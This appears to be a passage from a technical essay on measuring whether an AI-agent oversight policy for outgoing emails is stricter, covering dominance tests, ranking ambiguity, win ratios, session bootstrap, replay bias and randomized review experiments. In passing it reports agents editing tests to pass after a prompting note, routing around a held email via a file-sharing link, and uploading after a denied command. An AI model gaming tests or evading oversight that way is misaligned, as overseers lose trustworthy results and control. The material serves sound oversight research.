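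The general proof is difficult, but there is a short one for a finite list of interventions. Suppose each old result is paired with a different new result that is at least as restrictive. Whenever an old result falls in an upper set, its partner does too, so the number of results in that set cannot fall.

For the other direction, suppose every upper set contains at least as many new results as old ones, and take any group of old results. The interventions at least as restrictive as some member of the group form an upper set. This set contains the whole group, and the new results in it are the group's possible partners, so the group has at least as many possible partners as members. Since this holds for every group, Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about matching, gives every old result its own partner.

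Any score that respects the restrictiveness ordering can be written as a constant plus a weighted sum of upper-set indicators, with no negative weights. So if a policy change doesn't reduce the number of logged actions in any upper set, it can't lower the total score.

For the team's draft, the pairing leaves 980 results unchanged and moves 20 from allow: 5 to modify, 10 to escalate and 5 to block. Lindvall proves that requiring every pair to respect the order never reduces the number of results that can stay unchanged.

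The pairing matches totals, so the two results in a pair may belong to different emails. A policy could block 40 emails that the old one allowed and allow the 40 that the old one blocked. The totals would be identical, so every upper set would pass, but the emails the old policy treated as most dangerous would now go out. The company can claim that a policy is at least as strict for every logged email only if the "looser" and "incomparable" counts are both zero. Dominance is a weaker claim about the policy's overall mix of interventions.

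The pairing also measures how far a policy falls short of dominance. *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* (2026) treats the search for partners as a transport problem, with a penalty for each pair that violates the order. Dominance holds exactly when the smallest possible total penalty is zero. If each violation has a penalty of 1, the smallest total for the company's new policy is 17, the same number by which "modify or block" shrinks. All 17 violations pair an old modify with a new escalate. In the opposite direction the smallest total is 27, so one or two odd emails can't explain why neither policy dominates.

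### Trying every compatible ranking

The two compatible rankings produce net changes of +25 and −15, so the company should report the range, "between −15 and +25", and explain what determines the sign. If both ends of the range had the same sign, the choice of ranking would affect only the size of the change.

Longer lists of interventions can have many more rankings. Five interventions with no order among them have 5! = 120 rankings. *Sampling of multiple variables based on partial order set theory* (2019) notes that finding all the rankings is generally computationally hard. A company can instead sample rankings at random, but the sample may miss the extremes.

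The same paper describes a way to combine all the rankings into one by averaging each item's position across them. For the email, allow gets 1, block gets 4, and modify and escalate both get 2.5, which brings back the forced tie and its net change of +5.

### Finding the weights that reverse the result

Rankings ignore how far apart the interventions are, while scores have to put a number on each gap. Suppose allow scores 0, block scores 1, and modify and escalate score *m* and *e*, each somewhere between 0 and 1. On this scale, the earlier formula for the average score gives a change per 1,000 emails of

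5 − 22*m* + 22*e*.

This is positive unless *m* exceeds *e* by more than 5/22, or about 0.227.

| Score for modify | Score for escalate | Change per 1,000 emails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +27 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | +13.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −3.8 |
| 1 | 0 | −17 |

The extremes match two rows of the dominance table. Scoring escalate as 1 and modify as 0 gives the number of emails in "escalate or block", and swapping the two scores gives the number in "modify or block".

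For the team's draft, the change is 5 + 5*m* + 10*e*, which is between 5 and 20 for every permitted choice of weights, so people who disagree about the weights can still agree that this draft is stricter overall.

To call the other policy looser on average, someone has to believe that modify is stricter than escalate by more than the break-even point, 23% of the distance from allow to block. People who can't agree on exact scores may still agree on whether the gap is that large. If everyone accepts that it is no larger than 0.2, the change is at least 5 − 4.4 = 0.6, and the average score rises under all the weights that anyone accepts.

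The statistician Christoph Jansen and colleagues developed a general version of this approach, called generalized stochastic dominance. It uses a partial order and any partial information about the size of the gaps. One option dominates another if its average score is at least as high under every scoring consistent with the order and that information. With no information about gaps, the method reduces to the upper-set test. Each agreed limit on a gap excludes some scorings, so it can make more policies comparable but never fewer. The company would have to record who agreed to the limit of 0.2 and why, because the log contains no evidence for it.

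The change is positive for about 70% of the combinations of *m* and *e* between 0 and 1. This share is not a probability, because nobody chooses their priorities at random. A company that cares mainly about leaked account numbers may firmly hold weights in the other 30%.

### What statistical tests do with unordered pairs

Medical statisticians have the same problem when patients differ in several ways. Cancer staging, for example, scores the original tumour and its spread separately, so one patient may be worse on one scale and better on the other. Several methods compare groups of such patients, and they differ in how they treat pairs that cannot be ordered.

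One way to handle incomparable pairs is to count them as zero. Rosenbaum's *Some Poset Statistics* (1991) extends rank tests, including Wilcoxon's rank sum, to partially ordered data. Wilcoxon's test puts all the observations in order and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. RDocumentation gives code for a later test by Rosenbaum that scores each case by counting the cases that are lower on every measurement and subtracting those that are higher on every measurement. If one case is higher than another on some measurements and lower on others, the pair adds nothing to either score.

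That code also drops pairs that tie on any one measurement, and some interventions do tie. Allow and escalate have the same possible outcomes, and escalate and block have the same unreviewed outcomes. If those two criteria were the measurements, the code would keep only three of the five comparisons in the order. A company that uses the code should change the rule to "at least as restrictive on both and stricter on one".

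One option is to count incomparable pairs as ties, as Mao does in *Win Ratio for Partially Ordered Data*. Mao compares every member of one group with every member of the other and divides the number of wins by the number of losses, so ties don't affect the ratio. In one application, two radiologists rated 186 patients with liver disease, and a patient won a comparison only if neither radiologist gave them a worse rating and at least one gave them a better one.

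If a win means "stricter", the company's totals give a million comparisons between an email under the new policy and an email under the old one:

| Result for the new policy | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Stricter | 171,200 |
| Looser | 165,400 |
| Same intervention | 650,520 |
| Incomparable | 12,880 |

The win ratio is 171,200 / 165,400, or about 1.04. Mao proves that the underlying ratio is above 1 whenever one group dominates the other. But here the win ratio is above 1 without dominance, so it can't replace the upper-set test.

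Comparing every email with every other also wastes information. Mao's method suits patients, who usually receive only one of the treatments, whereas the company can run both policies on the same email. Comparing the two policies' actions on each email gives 35 wins and 30 losses, a ratio of 1.17. If modify ranks above escalate, the two methods give ratios on opposite sides of 1. The million pairs give 1.01, while the matched emails give 60 wins and 75 losses, or 0.80. Most of the wins and losses in the million pairs come from comparing a restricted email with an unrelated one that went out unchanged. The matched comparison is the right one for a replayed log, because the order was derived for interventions on the same email.

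*Generalized pairwise comparisons of prioritized outcomes in the two-sample problem* (Marc Buyse, 2010) introduced a method that requires researchers to rank the outcomes by importance. They compare each pair on the most important outcome and move to the next one only if the pair ties. This leaves few pairs unordered, but only because the researchers decided in advance which outcomes matter most.

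For the email, the two possible priorities produce the two compatible rankings. Modify ranks above escalate if possible outcomes come first, and below it if unreviewed outcomes come first. This method is reasonable for a company that has already decided account numbers must never leave the company, as long as the report states the priority.

Mao also describes a method by Mondal and Hinrichs, who assume that a total order lies behind the partial one and apply ordinary rank tests to it. Mao objects that such an order may not exist. A finite list of interventions always has a compatible ranking, but the difficulty here is that there are two, and we can't tell from the emails which is the hidden one.

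Mao prefers the win ratio to numeric scores because scores are arbitrary. That criticism is fair for a single set of scores, but ignoring incomparable pairs is also a choice, because it treats the 70 switches as no change. Whichever test the company uses, it should publish the number of incomparable pairs with the result.

### Resampling whole sessions

The transition table is exact for the 1,000 logged emails. If the company wants to predict how the policies will treat next month's email, it has to allow for chance. Treating every email as independent gives these approximate 95% confidence intervals:

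| Upper set | Change per 1,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Block | +5 | −5 to +15 |
| Modify or block | −17 | −37 to +3 |
| Escalate or block | +27 | +7 to +47 |
| Modify, escalate or block | +5 | −8 to +18 |

The growth of "escalate or block" is unlikely to be due to chance, even after correcting for testing four sets at once. This is good evidence that the old policy isn't stricter than the new one. There is weaker evidence that the new policy isn't stricter than the old one, because the interval for the change in "modify or block" just includes zero. A larger sample might show that this set doesn't really shrink.

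The company could claim that the new policy will dominate the old one only with evidence that none of the four sets shrinks, so a single wide interval leaves the question open.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because emails from the same agent session tend to resemble each other. Suppose all 45 emails that moved from modify to escalate came from one of many sessions, in which an agent wrote to 45 customers. The log then contains only one independent example of that behaviour, and the standard error of the count is about 45, compared with about 7 if the emails were independent.

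The remedy is to resample whole sessions, a form of the bootstrap. If the log contains 200 sessions, the company draws 200 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some sessions appear more than once and others not at all. It rebuilds the transition table from the drawn sessions and recalculates all four changes per 1,000 emails. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each change. Sessions that share a user or a project may need to be drawn together, for the same reason.

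### When a replayed log misleads

The emails in a log depend partly on how the old policy treated earlier ones. The log may therefore lack emails that a new policy would have led to, and resampling can't supply them.

Suppose the old policy blocked an email to an auditor because it contained account numbers, and the agent then wrote a trimmed version, which the policy allowed. The log contains two emails. In a replay, the new policy trims the first and allows the second, so the table records one change from block to modify and one unchanged allow. In live use, the first email would have gone out trimmed, and the agent would never have written the second, which the table still counts.

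Replaying the log can also miss actions that the new policy would prompt. If the new policy holds an email that the old one trimmed, the agent may try a file-sharing link while it waits. The log contains no such link, so the replay can't show how the new policy would treat it.

A comparison of single steps would carry over to whole sessions under a condition from probability theory. Lindvall, drawing on Kamae and colleagues, considers processes whose next state depends only on the present one. If a higher present state always makes the next state higher too, in the sense of dominance, then a process that starts higher can be paired with one that starts lower so that it stays higher at every step. Agents can easily break this condition, as in the *Tether* example, where denying one command let a later upload through.

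Online advertising has a similar problem with replays. Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence*, study the minimum prices that a platform sets in its automatic auctions. They separate three quantities that people often confuse:

- The **replay value** is what would have happened in the logged auctions if everybody had made the same bids.
- The **off-policy value** is an estimate from logs in which each option had a known chance of being chosen.
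- The **live effect** includes how advertisers change their bids and budgets in response.

The study's best pricing rule raised the platform's income by 47.7% in a replay and by 43.9% on later data. The researchers still recommended a live test before launch, because neither figure showed how advertisers would respond.

They also replayed only rules that kept or raised minimum prices. A log shows which completed sales a higher price would have ruled out, but not what would have happened at a lower price in an auction that ended without a sale. Interventions have the same asymmetry. If a stricter policy blocks an email that was sent, the log may show what the company would have lost or avoided, but if a looser policy releases an email that the old one blocked, the consequences are unknown because the email was never sent.

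### Randomising the interventions

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, avoid the replay problem by randomising interventions while agents work. Each time an agent proposes a tool call, the system chooses at random, with equal probability, whether to run the call directly or send it to a reviewer. The agent then continues from whatever happens, so the final result includes the effects of its reaction. Unlike the ALFWorld experiments by Zhang and colleagues, this method doesn't need to return an agent to an earlier state to try another option.

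The reviewer is another language model, GPT-6 Luna. The main test is a simulated shop where the agent handles customers' orders. In this test, the reviewer can approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer.

The same data can answer three different questions. For a call that cancels an order, they are:

- How much does reviewing this call help if later calls still have a 50% chance of review?
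- How much does it help if no later call gets a review?
- How much better is a policy that reviews every cancellation than one that never reviews anything?

The answers can differ because a review may change what the agent does next, including how many more calls it makes. For the same reason, adding up the effects of single reviews doesn't generally give the effect of a policy.

The calculation for the first question relies on knowing the odds of the coin. A model predicts the chance that the task succeeds with a review, *s*₁, and without one, *s*₀. If *Y* is 1 when the task succeeds and 0 when it fails, each call contributes

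- *s*₁ − *s*₀ + 2(*Y* − *s*₁) if the reviewer saw it, and
- *s*₁ − *s*₀ − 2(*Y* − *s*₀) if it ran directly.

The factor of 2 appears because each option had a probability of one half. Suppose the model predicts a 70% chance of success with a review and 60% without. If the call goes to review and the task succeeds, the contribution is 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.7. Single contributions like this are very noisy. Better predictions reduce the noise, but the average is correct in expectation even if the predictions are poor.

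The other two questions are harder to answer because few runs follow the policy of interest from start to finish. Sawarni and colleagues fit a statistical model of how each review changes the result and use it to correct for the later coin flips. Those answers are reliable only if the model has the right form.

The shop test ran two agents, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, 2,280 times each. For GPT-5 nano, reviews raised the success rate both for calls that looked something up and for calls that changed something. The effect was clearly positive for cancelling orders and changing items, but uncertain for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups made almost no difference on average, but reviewing lookups of account details did help, which the average alone would not show.

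Sawarni and colleagues checked the model by running nine selective policies directly, with 456 new runs each. All nine did better than never reviewing, both in the direct runs and in the model's estimates. For eight of the nine, the direct estimate fell within the model's confidence interval. This is encouraging, but both sets of intervals are wide enough that the direct and modeled results could still differ.

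In a second test on a simulated phone, reviewing calls about time and calculations raised the task score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Reviewing only calls to the tool that builds timestamps raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). With 33 tools and 49 groups of calls, some large effects will appear by chance, and the intervals don't correct for this. Sawarni and colleagues suggest treating such results as candidates for a separate trial.

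A third test reversed the method to find when an agent is easiest to corrupt. After a failed attempt at a coding problem, the agent randomly received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The harmful note raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and by 9.4 after the fifth, when only one attempt remained. It raised the rate by 5.7 points when at least 80% of the tests already passed, but by 0.3 when fewer than half did. An oversight layer might therefore do more good by checking an agent that has almost finished than one that has just started. The test used a single small model, Qwen3.5 Flash, and the intervals for the first and fifth failures overlap.

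The experiments measure whether a review improves the result, which the company needs to know for the fifth step. These effects don't measure strictness, because review is incomparable with direct execution when the reviewer can replace a call.

The company could use the same design to compare modify with escalate. For emails where either is acceptable, it would choose between them at random and record what left the company, whether the work got done and how long the review took. The experiment can only compare options that have some chance of being chosen. The company shouldn't randomly allow emails that contain account numbers, so the experiment can't measure what allowing them would do.

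The method assumes that an intervention in one session doesn't affect another, but sessions share the same human reviewers. If random escalation lengthens the queue, reviewers may pay less attention to every email in it, as Claude Code's testers did after many prompts. Shekhar and Howard recommend switchback experiments for markets where auctions affect each other. The company could similarly use one policy for the whole queue on some days and the other on the rest, in random order.

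### Measuring harm, work and reviewer time

A strictness score usually stands in for something else, such as fewer leaks. It is better to measure those things directly.

Consider only the 70 emails that switched between modify and escalate, and suppose that all of them contain account numbers. Reviewers can approve an email in full or refuse it, and each review takes four minutes. The new policy sends 45 of these emails to reviewers instead of trimming them, and trims 25 instead of sending them to reviewers. The effects depend on how often reviewers approve:

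| Effect of the 70 switches | Reviewers approve 90% | Reviewers approve 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that leave with account numbers | 18 more | 2 more |
| Order lists that never arrive | 2 more | 18 more |
| Emails that leave without a human decision | 20 fewer | 20 fewer |
| Reviewer time | 80 minutes more | 80 minutes more |

The switches mostly cause leaks when reviewers are lenient and mostly stop useful work when reviewers are strict. The transition table is the same in both cases, so no strictness score calculated from it could distinguish them.

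The company may be able to choose a policy from these figures. If reviewers approve 90% of emails and the company cares far more about leaks than about unsupervised sending, the new policy is a poor choice, but that doesn't make it looser.

The company should also measure leaks and lost work for the other changes in the table. An email that moved from allow to block counts as "stricter" whether the block prevented a leak or delayed a payment.

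### Reporting an incomparable result

If neither policy dominates, the report should say so in its opening lines and name the person who made the choice. For the company, it might read:

Of 1,000 logged emails, the new policy treats 35 more strictly and 30 less strictly. Another 70 switch between automatic trimming and human review, which we do not rank against each other, so neither policy is stricter overall. If we did rank them, the new policy would treat either 25 more emails strictly than leniently or 15 more leniently than strictly, compared with the old one, depending on which intervention we called stricter. The head of data protection chose the new policy because she considers unsupervised sending the greater risk. The log does not show how agents will react to it, so we will test it live for a month.

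This lets a reader who disagrees with the choice dispute it directly, whereas "The new policy is 2.5% stricter" would leave them only a calculation to dispute.

A company can run only one policy, so somebody has to choose it, but they can do that without reducing the comparison to one number. Many managers will object that they need one, because a board has little time and a single line is easier to read than a dashboard with four counts and a range. Shekhar and Howard's system instead gives one of four recommendations: launch, test live, hold or redesign. In their case study, five simpler methods picked the same pricing rule as the full system, but each would have launched it without a live test. The extra information changed what the platform should do, even though it didn't change which rule looked best.

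A single number is also harmless when every reasonable way of calculating it gives the same sign, as it did for the team's draft that passed the dominance test. When the sign depends on the weights, a company that still needs a score, perhaps to trigger an alert, should fix the weights before it sees the results and publish those weights with the break-even point. A board that wants only one figure could instead ask how many emails were sent with account numbers in them, which doesn't require ranking modify against escalate.
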